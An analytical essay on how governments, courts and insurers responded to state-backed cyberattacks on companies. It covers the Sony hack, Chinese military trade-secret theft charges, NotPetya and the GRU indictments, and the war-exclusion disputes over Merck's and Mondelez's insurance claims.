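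The group's other targets are the best answer to Schneier's doubt about motive. It also targeted AMC Theatres, which planned to show *The Interview*, and Mammoth Screen, a British company developing a drama about a nuclear scientist captured in North Korea. Thieves, or a former employee with a grudge against Sony, would have had little reason to target a British television drama, but North Korea's government had publicly threatened the drama's makers in August 2014.

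The case against Park is weaker than the case against North Korea. Shields links him to the conspiracy mainly through his employer and overlapping accounts, some of which several people may have used. Shields was also writing to establish probable cause, not to prove guilt at a trial, and the wiping had destroyed evidence needed for a complete reconstruction. In February 2021 prosecutors charged two more men in an indictment that attributed the group's crimes to revenge or financial gain (U.S. Secret Service, 2021). No court has tested any of this evidence in a trial of the accused.

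The complaint allowed the Treasury to sanction a named person for the hacking, which it had not done in January 2015. The Treasury blocked the assets of Park and Chosun Expo on the day prosecutors unsealed the charges, nearly four years after the attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

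### Destruction, coercion and free speech

In a December 2014 statement, the FBI said it had seen many intrusions, but that this one stood out because it was both destructive and coercive. It accused North Korea of trying to significantly harm an American business and suppress Americans' right to express themselves, and called this intimidation "outside the bounds of acceptable state behavior". The FBI did not use the phrase "critical infrastructure" or claim that the damage threatened the economy as a whole.

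The Sony hackers combined destruction with coercion. If they had wiped Sony's computers without making a demand, the United States would have faced an expensive act of sabotage. They could also have threatened the cinemas without touching a computer, but the leaks and the wiping made the threat more believable, because people who had done so much damage to Sony might do more. The hackers also got what they wanted, if only for a week. Bob Goodlatte and John Conyers, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, objected to this. In the committee's *Goodlatte & Conyers* (2014), they refused to let "terrorists or a narcissistic dictator" decide what Americans could make and distribute.

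Senator John McCain called the hack an act of war, a phrase North Korea had already applied to Sony's film *The Interview*. DeSimone and Horton take North Korea's claim more seriously than most Americans did, because the country's constitution enshrines the Kim family's authority and ridicule of Kim therefore counts as an attack on the state. McCain's claim is hard to support because the hackers wiped computers but injured nobody.

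Obama avoided that difficulty by calling the hack "cyber vandalism", but the term poorly described an attack in which, by his own government's account, a foreign state had threatened American audiences with violence. It was also hard to reconcile with the FBI's claim two days earlier that the hack was exceptional. His promise of a proportional response made more sense, because a government can respond firmly to something that is not war.

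Other critics thought the government was making too much of the hack. emptywheel, a national security blog, argued that the hackers had attacked Sony's property and its right to profit from its speech, not anyone's First Amendment rights, and that Sony had been "unbelievably negligent". The blog was right about the First Amendment, which restrains American governments, not North Korea's. But in December 2014 a foreign threat still deprived people of the chance to see a film.

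Some evidence supports the complaint about negligence. Visitors from a security firm said that three weeks before the wiping, they had walked into Sony's unlocked and unattended information security office, where the computers were also unlocked. But Joe Demarest, a senior FBI official, thought the attack would have got past 90% of internet defences.

Friedman writes that one side of the White House debate "would have likely" argued that helping a careless company would weaken other companies' incentive to protect themselves, though he cites no one who took part. That worry is reasonable when a government pays for repairs, but the sanctions on North Korean officials seem unlikely to have led another studio to cut its security budget, since they gave Sony no money and restored none of its files.

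Michael Daniel, Obama's cyber coordinator, explained the government's limits differently in CyberScoop's *Policy tied Obama's hands in cyberspace, says White House Cybersecurity Coordinator*. He said the government could not stand between a company and a foreign attacker as it would in the physical world, because Americans had chosen not to let it control what enters the country's networks. On this view, officials could not have been expected to stop the malicious email that reached Sony in September. They could only decide what to do about North Korea afterwards, and Daniel stressed that the response to a cyberattack does not have to be another cyberattack.

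### A film studio as critical infrastructure

Friedman also supposes that officials debated whether Sony was critical infrastructure and concluded that it was not. Part of his reasoning is sound, since losing one studio would not have a debilitating effect on the country. But the government's list of critical sectors includes "commercial facilities", and the *Commercial Facilities Sector* page of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists motion picture studios as an example, along with casinos, hotels and campgrounds.

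Like Friedman, Paul Rosenzweig, a former deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote that Sony was not critical infrastructure. He corrected himself the next day in *Entertainment IS Critical Infrastructure*, but called the classification "faintly ludicrous" and observed that "America will not collapse if Hollywood is dark".

The sanctions order applied to North Korean officials whatever their government had attacked, so Sony's classification does not help explain the American response. The attack mattered because the hackers were trying to stop Sony from releasing a film. A foreign government that can do that to one studio can make others avoid the same subject, and officials could object to that without waiting for the economy to suffer.

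### The casino company that got a quieter response

In February 2014, nine months before the Sony attack, hackers wiped drives and shut down email at Las Vegas Sands, the world's largest casino company. The attack caused about $40 million in damage, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Carlin called it the first major destructive cyberattack on American soil with a foreign state behind it. The Hill's *Iranian hackers downed Adelson's casino empire* reported that the company suspected the hackers were retaliating for chief executive Sheldon Adelson's hawkish views on the Middle East. Adelson was a prominent supporter of Israel who had talked publicly about bombing Iran.

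The attack on Sands closely resembled the one on Sony. Both destroyed data, and both appear to have punished Americans for something they had said about a hostile government. Both companies belonged to the same official infrastructure sector. Carlin said that both had also reported the attacks promptly and worked closely with the FBI, so a lack of cooperation from Sands does not explain why the United States treated the two attacks differently.

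Sands initially disclosed only that hackers had stolen customers' data. Bloomberg revealed the extent of the damage on 11 December 2014, eight days before the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. US intelligence officials did not publicly implicate Iran until late February 2015, a year after the attack on Sands. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, then told a Senate committee that the attacks on Sands and Sony showed Iran and North Korea to be "motivated and unpredictable cyber-actors", according to The Register (2015). In his written testimony, he said only that "Iranian actors" had been implicated. When Carlin reviewed the two cases that autumn, he mentioned sanctions over Sony but none over Sands.

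Secrecy partly explains the different responses. The Sony hackers published their messages and the stolen files, so the government faced questions about the attack every day. For most of 2014, few people outside Sands knew that it had been attacked. But even after Bloomberg reported the Sands attack, officials waited another eleven weeks to mention Iran.

emptywheel's *Why Didn't the Government Make a Bigger Deal About Iranians Hacking Sheldon* (2015) suggests other reasons, all of them guesses. Investigators may have been unable to prove that the hackers worked for the Iranian state, and Adelson may have been a less appealing victim than Hollywood. The administration was also negotiating with Iran over its nuclear programme. The last guess is plausible, because new sanctions would have been awkward while diplomats were discussing which old ones to lift. The United States had no comparable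 negotiations with North Korea to protect.

The attempt to coerce Sony may also have influenced the US response. By the time the public learned of the attack on Sands, the company had already absorbed the damage and nobody was waiting to see whether it would give in. When Obama spoke about Sony, the company had just cancelled a film and the threat to cinemas was three days old.

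## Why were Chinese officers charged with stealing trade secrets?

On 19 May 2014, six months before the attack on Sony, the Justice Department announced criminal charges against five officers of China's army, the PLA, for breaking into the networks of five companies and a trade union. Unlike the Sony attack, these intrusions did not involve wiping a network or threatening cinemas. In *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the Press Conference Announcing U.S. Charges*, Holder called these the first charges against known state actors for hacking American commercial targets. He said the hacking appeared to have no purpose except to help state-owned companies and other interests in China.

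### Six victims

The officers worked for Unit 61398, a signals intelligence unit in Shanghai. According to the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), three of them broke into the victims' networks or tried to, and the other two managed the internet addresses that the group used. The hackers usually got in by sending an employee a malicious email, as the Sony hackers later did. These emails were made to look like a colleague's. The hackers then routed their traffic through other hijacked computers in the United States so that it didn't lead straight back to China. The evidence included their office hours. At one provider, they typically switched their addresses on when the Shanghai working day began, switched them off for lunch and overnight, and left them off all weekend.

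| Victim | What the hackers took | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, a designer of nuclear plants | Pipe designs and executives' emails | A state-owned nuclear company, its customer and possible future rival |
| SolarWorld's US subsidiaries | Thousands of emails and files on finances, production and legal strategy | Chinese solar manufacturers facing its trade complaints |
| US Steel | Names and descriptions of about 1,750 computers | Chinese steelmakers it was fighting in trade cases |
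| Allegheny Technologies, a specialty metals company | Usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees | A state-owned steel company, both its partner and its opponent in a trade dispute |
| United Steelworkers, a union | Senior staff's emails about trade strategy | Chinese exporters whose practices it opposed |
| Alcoa, an aluminium company | 2,907 emails and 863 attachments, taken by people the investigators had not identified | A state-owned aluminium company, its partner in a mining deal |

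The timing and content of the thefts suggest a commercial motive. One officer stole Allegheny's passwords the day after the board of its Chinese joint venture met in Shanghai. He stole emails from the union two days after its president urged Congress to allow duties on Chinese exports. The files taken from SolarWorld included cash-flow spreadsheets that a competitor could use to work out how long the company would survive a price war.

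It is less clear who received the stolen information. The prosecutors' best evidence of a customer is that a state-owned steel company hired Unit 61398 to build a "secret" database about the iron and steel industries, including American companies. The solar files have no obvious recipient. Greg Austin, a scholar of Chinese cyber policy, pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) that about 400 Chinese firms fit the description in the charges.

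### Reading the seller's email

Westinghouse is the clearest case. In July 2007, after two years of negotiations, it agreed to build four of its AP1000 nuclear plants in China for a state-owned company. The contracts gave the customer some of the technology but restricted its use. The customer could not, for example, export components for plants that competed with Westinghouse's or use them for military purposes.

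Prosecutors allege that on 6 May 2010 an officer named Sun Kailiang copied the specifications for the nuclear plant's pipes, their supports and their routes through the buildings. A competitor with these files could build a similar plant without paying for the research or being bound by the contract's restrictions.

That September the two companies began negotiating over more plants. Westinghouse wanted an agreement in time for a Chinese state visit to Washington in January 2011. Sun broke in again on 30 December, 3 January and 5 January, and each time took emails from six employees' accounts. The stolen messages, some of them the chief executive's, discussed how Westinghouse planned to reach a deal and whether its customer might become a competitor. They would have been very useful to the Chinese negotiators. Between 2010 and 2012 the hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes from Westinghouse,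 or roughly 700,000 pages.

Holder objected specifically to military hacking for the benefit of state-owned companies. His rule therefore covers this case, even if the Chinese government regarded the hacking as state business because the state owned the customer.

### A line drawn by policy

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts, only two of which concern trade secrets. The other 29 cover conspiracy, unauthorised access, damage to computers and identity theft.

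Most of the charges rest on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also bars companies from hacking back. The act makes it a crime to take information from almost any internet-connected computer without permission, whatever the motive. A commercial motive mainly affects the sentence, raising the maximum for a first offence from one year to five. The same increase applies if the information is worth more than $5,000 or if the theft furthers another crime or civil wrong, and prosecutors alleged all three.

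The two trade secret counts rest on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Economic espionage is stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it. The benefit need not be commercial, so an officer who copied a contractor's secret missile design for the PLA could be guilty. For ordinary trade secret theft, the thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the theft will harm the owner.

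So neither statute separates commercial espionage from spying for national security. The United States made that distinction as a matter of policy, by deciding whom to charge. Holder said his government does not collect intelligence to give American companies a competitive advantage, but he did not say it never spies on foreign companies. The computer fraud law also exempts the authorised work of US intelligence agencies.

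In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the charges rested on fabricated facts and that China's government and military had never taken part in cyber theft of trade secrets. He accused the United States of hacking Chinese government departments, companies and universities, and announced that China was suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. His accusation was easy to believe because Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked documents about American surveillance a year earlier. China was still complaining of American "double standards" in March 2025, when its foreign ministry responded to a later set of charges in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025).

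Critics outside China also objected that the line suits the United States. American companies own a great deal of technology worth stealing, and American intelligence agencies are very good at the kinds of spying the line permits. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) cites Herbert Lin, a cyber policy scholar, as saying that the line carefully exempts a wide range of espionage. The Diplomat's *China-US Cyber Agreements* (2015) questions whether the line is coherent. Private companies do most of America's scientific research, so a government that steals foreign science to keep up must eventually share it with some of them. On this view, the two countries collect the same things and differ only in who receives them.

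The first objection can be answered, because a rule can suit the country that proposed it and still be worth having. This one also binds American agencies, and any country with successful companies gains from it. No state would give up spying for its own security, but few need stolen pipe designs for that, so states can realistically accept the rule. The second objection is harder to answer. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, notes that hackers often take data, such as navigation technology, that could serve military and economic ends equally well. Investigators cannot tell which kind of spying it is unless they can see what happens to the files.

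### Personnel files and credit records

In June 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees. GantNews reported that they had taken 21.5 million records and that officials blamed China. The theft was far larger than any in the 2014 indictment, yet it brought no comparable charges. This is consistent with the American distinction between spying for a government and stealing for companies. Another government's personnel files can help a spy agency find people to recruit or blackmail, but they are of little use to a steel company. Clapper, the intelligence director, admitted that month that American agencies would have taken the same opportunity.

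The case of Su Bin fits less well. Su owned a Chinese aviation technology company, and prosecutors charged him in 2014 with helping to steal data on an American military transport plane and two fighter jets. Few company files are closer to national security than fighter designs. But Su was a businessman, and prosecutors at first described his partners only as people connected to organisations in China. *Attribution by Indictment*, a 2019 essay by the international law professor Keitner, notes that prosecutors did not call them PLA Air Force hackers until 2016.

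In February 2020 prosecutors went further and charged four members of the PLA with hacking Equifax, one of the largest American credit bureaus. The hackers had taken the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 145 million Americans in 2017. The theft looks much more like the one from OPM than the one from Westinghouse, since a spy agency could use credit records to find officials with money troubles, and no Chinese company obviously stood to benefit. Prosecutors still included economic espionage in the charges because they treated Equifax's compiled data and the design of its databases as trade secrets.

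William Barr, then attorney general, acknowledged that the United States does not normally prosecute other countries' soldiers and intelligence officers for doing their jobs, but he argued that the indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data, like commercial espionage, deserved an exception. That exception does not follow from a rule against spying to help companies. It is also hard to reconcile with the silence over OPM, unless the distinction is that OPM was a government agency and Equifax was a private company. The difference in ownership did matter legally, because a company's database can be a trade secret. Prosecutors had also become much more willing to charge foreign hackers by then. Keitner counts ten such indictments in 2018 alone.

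### The Obama–Xi commitment

In 2015 the Obama administration moved from charges to threats of sanctions. It created a cyber sanctions programme in April, and by late summer newspapers reported that it was preparing to use the programme against Chinese companies. On 16 September Obama called the theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

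Nine days later he and President Xi Jinping announced in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", according to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). They also agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline.

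The last phrase of the commitment matters most because, as Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said About Chinese Economic* explains, it leaves both governments free to steal intellectual property for other purposes, which both wanted. The word "knowingly" leaves another gap, because a government can avoid asking what its contractors do outside working hours. The ministers were to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help, but nobody had the job of checking whether the theft had stopped. Obama kept the sanctions available and said in *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) that the question was whether actions would follow words.

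The commitment did help the rule spread. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Deal Takes Norm Against Economic Espionage Global*, the United States had not persuaded allies or adversaries to adopt it before then. China made a similar deal with Britain a month later, and in November 2015 the G20 group of large economies accepted the same principle.

### Why the intrusions fell

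FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 successful intrusions, 182 of them into the networks of American organisations. The number under way each month peaked at just over 70 in September 2013 and had fallen to about 10 by the beginning of September 2015, according to MIT Technology Review. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% in two years. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mostly on its customers' networks, and a count of intrusions does not measure how much the hackers stole. But the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency also reported a decline.

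Obama and Xi's commitment cannot explain most of the decline, which FireEye dates from mid-2014, more than a year before the commitment and just after the indictment of the five officers. The charges are a more plausible cause, and FireEye thinks American pressure probably contributed.

Xi was also reorganising the PLA, centralising its hacking and cracking down on corruption. Some officers may have been selling stolen files without Beijing's approval. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argued that China kept its word because it wanted a modern, less corrupt army, not because it felt bound to. The steel company's private database gives this theory some support.

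Or perhaps the hackers became harder to catch. Austin thought they had stopped taking everything they could reach and begun choosing their targets, which would reduce the number of intrusions but not necessarily the value of what they took. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* adds that some may have turned to other countries, since Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in early 2016. These explanations are compatible, and FireEye's figures cannot distinguish between them. For example, an indictment that embarrassed Xi could have given him another reason to discipline officers he already wanted to control.

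The theft continued despite the fall in attacks. FireEye found 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. Chinese hackers were later charged with stealing from the engineering company Siemens and the satellite-navigation company Trimble for commercial advantage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 but that China was now "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, Reuters reported. A month later the United States charged two hackers linked to China's civilian intelligence ministry, the MSS, with stealing from companies around the world. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued supporting statements.

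### Charging people out of reach

None of the five officers has stood trial. Benjamin Wittes of the Brookings Institution wondered whether the indictment was just "a very sophisticated form of legal PR".

John Carlin, who oversaw the case, compares the charges to a No Trespassing sign. He told Harvard Law School that if an owner lets people keep walking across a lawn, they can eventually gain a legal right to do so, and that China had been hacking so noisily that its behaviour risked becoming accepted in the same way. The analogy has some basis, since customary international law develops from what states do and what other states tolerate. Charges also have the same practical uses as any other public attribution, and Keitner adds that they make it easier for allies to join in the accusation. But they have been a poor deterrent, given how much hacking has followed.

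Police occasionally arrest one of the accused outside China. Canadian police arrested Su Bin, who pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Xu Yanjun, a deputy division director in the MSS, was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States to face trial. He tried to obtain the design of a jet engine fan from GE Aviation, mainly by recruiting employees, though he also arranged for malware to be put on a French engineer's laptop. The FBI took over his correspondence with one GE employee and offered Xu a meeting in Europe. Belgian authorities arrested him when he arrived in April 2018, and a judge in Cincinnati later sentenced him to 20 years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage*. He served much less because President Biden granted him clemency in November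 2024, in an exchange that freed three Americans held in China, according to *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies* (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024).

The latest arrest is of an alleged MSS contractor rather than an officer. Italy extradited Xu Zewei in April 2026 to face charges that he stole COVID-19 research from American universities and took part in the Microsoft Exchange campaign. The charges also cover a break-in at a law firm, where the hackers allegedly searched mailboxes for information about American policymakers. That search is hard to describe as commercial espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* lists counts of fraud, hacking and identity theft, but none of economic espionage.

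According to the U.S. Department of Justice, prosecutors obtained his indictment in November 2023 and kept it secret until Italian police arrested him as he left a plane from China. Announcing it in 2023 would have made the accusation public sooner, but it would also have given him reason to avoid traveling to Milan.

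## How did governments answer Russian attacks that destroyed company systems?

On 27 June 2017 Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, released NotPetya, malware that made computers unusable. The Chinese officers charged in 2014, by contrast, had wanted files, so they had reason to leave their victims' computers running. NotPetya was aimed at Ukraine but also hit companies across Europe, Asia and the Americas. It cost them far more than North Korea's attack had cost Sony, yet the United States took eight months to accuse Russia and never claimed to have suffered an armed attack.

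### From accounting software to factories

The American drug maker Merck, like other companies with business in Ukraine, used a Ukrainian program called M.E.Doc to send invoices and tax data to the government there. Before mid-April 2017, hackers broke into the developer's systems and gained access to the updates it sent to customers. They hid a backdoor in these updates, and Merck's server in Ukraine downloaded them automatically. The hackers could then inspect customers' networks and send commands disguised as routine update checks, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division's *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling in Merck's later dispute with its insurers. (The SVR, a different Russian service, later used software updates to spy on customers of SolarWinds.)

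NotPetya encrypted a computer's data and displayed a ransom demand. Some victims paid within hours, but most users could not recover their files. It also spread by itself from machine to machine, infecting about 10,000 of Merck's computers in 90 seconds, 20,000 in five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. The infection took factories offline and disrupted research and sales. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. The court found no evidence that it had injured or killed anyone.

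Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, as Axios reported in *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), and FedEx put the cost to its European subsidiary, TNT Express, at about $400 million. The Oreo maker Mondelez claimed more than $100 million for damage that included 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

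The usual estimate of the total, more than $10 billion, comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed to *Wired* in 2018. The figure is rough. Press estimates in February 2018 were closer to $1.2 billion, and individual companies' losses are hard to add up because insurance claims can include items that company accounts record differently.

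### The response, from 2018 to 2020

Britain blamed Russia for the NotPetya attack on 15 February 2018. A Foreign Office minister said the government had judged that "the Russian government, specifically the Russian military" was responsible, DW reported. The United States made the same accusation hours later, and Australia, Canada and New Zealand soon joined in. In a four-sentence statement that included no evidence, the White House called NotPetya part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine, described the attack as "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". A national security official would not explain what those would be, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

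On 15 March, the Treasury sanctioned the GRU and several of its leaders under section 224 of Congress's 2017 Russia law, citing both NotPetya and interference in the 2016 presidential election. But the United States had already sanctioned the GRU over the election in December 2016, so the new listing probably had little added effect on the agency.

The European Union did not impose cyber sanctions until 30 July 2020. That first round included the GRU's Main Centre for Special Technologies, also known as Unit 74455, for NotPetya and for attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Britain was still applying EU sanctions as it completed its departure from the bloc, and it carried the listing over into its own cyber sanctions regime at the end of the year.

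American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 in October 2020. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection With Worldwide Deployment* accuses four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. The charges also cover attacks on Ukraine's power grid, the 2017 French elections, the 2018 Winter Olympics, investigators of the Novichok poisonings in Britain, and organisations in Georgia.

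The indictment lists three NotPetya victims: TNT Express, the Pennsylvania hospital network Heritage Valley, and a large, unnamed American drug manufacturer that is almost certainly Merck. Together they lost nearly $1 billion, less than Merck alone claimed from its insurers. Heritage Valley lost access to its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, and to its administrative systems for almost a month.

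The prosecutors charged the officers with conspiracy, wire fraud, identity theft and intentionally damaging computers. An ordinary criminal could face the same charges, and none of them required proof that the attacks had threatened the country. All of these measures took far longer than the response to the Sony hack, although Sony's losses were much smaller.

### Why the allies did not call it an armed attack

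Gavin Williamson, then Britain's defence secretary, came closest to calling NotPetya an armed attack. Fortune (2018) reported that he spoke of "a new era of warfare", but he did not claim a right to use force in response. The conflict mentioned in the American statement was the one between Russia and Ukraine.

One possible explanation is that Russia did not intend to hit American or British companies. Most of the damage was in Ukraine (80%, according to an estimate by the security company ESET, cited by Axios), and the White House accused Russia of recklessness towards everyone else. Intent matters politically because a government has less reason to fear another attack if it was not the target of the first. But lack of intent can't be the whole explanation, because neither the British nor the American statement called NotPetya an armed attack on Ukraine, which Russia certainly did intend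 to hit.

The malware's route is a weaker explanation for how governments responded. After NotPetya entered Merck through a tax program in a foreign office, it copied itself across the company's network in minutes, as its developers had designed it to do. Nobody had to make a further decision for it to get from Ukraine to New Jersey. The foreign entry point makes the harm to Merck's American factories sound remote, but few people would call the damage indirect if a missile aimed at Ukraine had strayed into a factory in Poland.

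Delay would have been an obstacle to self-defence. Force must be necessary, and by February 2018 there was no attack left to stop. A military strike would have looked like punishment, which the law of self-defence does not allow. But governments could still have described the original attack as an armed attack. The delay was also partly their own choice, because governments that thought they had suffered an armed attack would presumably have hurried to say who was responsible.

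The kind of damage explains the governments' response better than any of these reasons. NotPetya destroyed data and cost companies money, but it did not cause the deaths or physical destruction that most governments look for when deciding whether a cyberattack counts as force. Even the few governments that might count economic harm, including Denmark, where Maersk is based, mean harm to a whole economy. Losses of $10 billion, spread over 64 countries, did not cripple the American or British economy.

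Heritage Valley is the hardest case for this explanation. The Justice Department said that Heritage Valley's loss of its systems had threatened public health and safety. If patients had died because surgeons could not see their records, the United States would have had a much stronger legal claim. It might still have chosen not to make that claim, because a president who says Russia has carried out an armed attack will face demands to use force against a nuclear power.

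### Other charges against the GRU

Prosecutors have brought several other cases against GRU officers. Companies were seldom the main targets.

| Date of charges | Accused | Main alleged targets | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | 12 GRU officers | Democratic Party organisations and the 2016 US election | A supplier of software for checking voter registrations |
| October 2018 | 7 GRU officers | Anti-doping bodies and chemical weapons inspectors | Westinghouse |
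| September 2024 | 5 GRU officers and a civilian | Ukrainian government computers, shortly before the 2022 invasion | None among the main targets |

Westinghouse, whose pipe designs Chinese officers allegedly stole in 2010, also appears in a Russian case. The GRU may have had a different aim, since the company was supplying nuclear fuel to Ukraine. The 2024 charges concern a different GRU unit from the one behind NotPetya, but they suggest that sanctions and indictments had not stopped the agency from using destructive malware.

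### Was NotPetya a "hostile or warlike action"?

Governments could avoid deciding whether NotPetya was an act of war, but insurers had hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Merck had bought 26 "all risks" property policies, which expressly covered the destruction or corruption of data. They provided up to $1.75 billion in coverage above a $150 million deductible, but excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government, its armed forces or its agents.

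Most of the insurers refused to pay in August 2018, the month Merck sued. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely responsible. Merck disputed this, but the judges did not have to settle the question because they decided that the exclusion did not apply even if Russia was to blame.

The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not fit and relied on "hostile", which they took to cover any government action showing ill will. The trial judge rejected this in December 2021. He noted that insurers had kept virtually the same wording for years while cyberattacks by states became more common, so Merck could reasonably assume that the wording meant traditional warfare. The appeals court agreed in May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that an exclusion applies, and the judges thought this one required military action.

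The judges also looked at how courts had treated similar war exclusions. An insurer did not have to pay for a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare during military operations. But insurers had to pay for a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up, since the airline had no part in any warlike operation. The judges concluded that such exclusions apply only when the loss has a clear connection to war or at least to a military objective.

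That is a sensible reading of the older cases, but it is less clear that NotPetya falls outside it. The Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division described the attack as "wholly outside the context of any armed conflict or military objective", but the White House had said that Russia's military launched it as part of the conflict in Ukraine. The trial judge reasoned that insurers who wanted to exclude cyberattacks by states could have said so in the policy. This is more convincing because it does not depend on what Russia was trying to do. Simmons & Simmons think that an English court might well have reached a different conclusion.

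The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal and scheduled argument for 4 January 2024. The day before, three insurers filed papers with the court about a confidential settlement, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The dispute initially involved more than 30 insurers. The eight that remained were contesting roughly $700 million, just under 40% of Merck's total coverage.

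Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich American over a property policy whose exclusion was nearly identical to Merck's. Zurich took eleven months to reject the claim (Garrie and Rosen, 2019), and Mondelez sued in Illinois in October 2018. The two companies settled in late 2022, near the end of the trial, so the Illinois court never ruled on whether the exclusion applied. Zurich said only that they had "mutually resolved the matter", according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*.

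### Why the ruling did not bind Washington

The judges in Merck's case interpreted a contract by asking what a company buying the policy would reasonably have understood, and they resolved doubts in the buyer's favour. A government deciding whether it has suffered an armed attack has to apply the UN Charter, which contains no such presumption. The US government was not a party to the case, and a New Jersey court cannot decide when the president may use force. The judges also declined to define which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

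A government can avoid calling a conflict a war without changing what an insurer owes, as an older New Jersey case shows. A mine killed an American soldier in Korea, and his life insurance policy excluded extra payment for deaths from military service "in time of war". The claimant argued that Korea was only a "police action" because Congress had not declared war. In 1953, the court held that "war" in a private contract has its ordinary meaning, and that Korea was obviously a war.

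Four experts in international law still worried about the effect of the Merck case. They told the appeals court that the US government had been careful not to broaden the legal meaning of "war" and "hostilities" to cover all sorts of malicious hacking. One of them later warned in Transnational Litigation Blog's *International Law and Insurance Litigation* that interpretations from insurance cases could "spill over" into other fields. The risk seems modest because, although international lawyers treat national courts' decisions as evidence of a state's view of the law, a dispute about the word "hostile" in a property policy would be weak evidence of the American position on self-defence.

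### How insurers rewrote the exclusion

Insurers began to replace the old wording before the Merck case ended. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, published four model clauses. One of them, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), excludes cyber operations that seriously disrupt a state's essential services or harm its security or defence. It also excludes certain retaliatory operations between seven named states, including the United States, China and Russia.

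This clause made a government's accusation the main evidence of who was responsible. Until a government made one, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible and withhold payment, so a NotPetya victim could have waited eight months for Britain and the United States to accuse Russia. If the government took unreasonably long or never named anyone, the insurer had to prove a state's responsibility with other evidence.

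The revised version of January 2023, the Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), drops the list of powers and the rule against paying during the wait. An official accusation is now only one kind of evidence that the insurer and the policyholder may consider. The clause defines war as armed conflict involving physical force, so a cyberattack alone does not count as war. But its definition of a cyber operation now includes copying information as well as destroying it, so an insurer could refuse to pay for a state's theft of information if it did major harm to a country's security or defence.

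Lloyd's required a suitable exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks in all standalone cyber policies from March 2023. The requirement was controversial, and some Lloyd's underwriters thought it put them at a disadvantage against insurers elsewhere, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024).

The 2023 wording might not have helped Merck. It protects bystanders, so an insurer must still pay for damage to computers in New Jersey if a cyber operation cripples Ukraine's essential services. But that protection does not apply if the operation is part of a war. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, and an insurer could quote the White House's statement to argue that NotPetya was part of that war. Some insurers had offered clauses that covered such losses outside the warring countries. Lloyd's banned these clauses from January 2025, as its chief underwriting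 officer explained in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024). It now allows the cover only if the insurer grants it explicitly, for example in a separate product.

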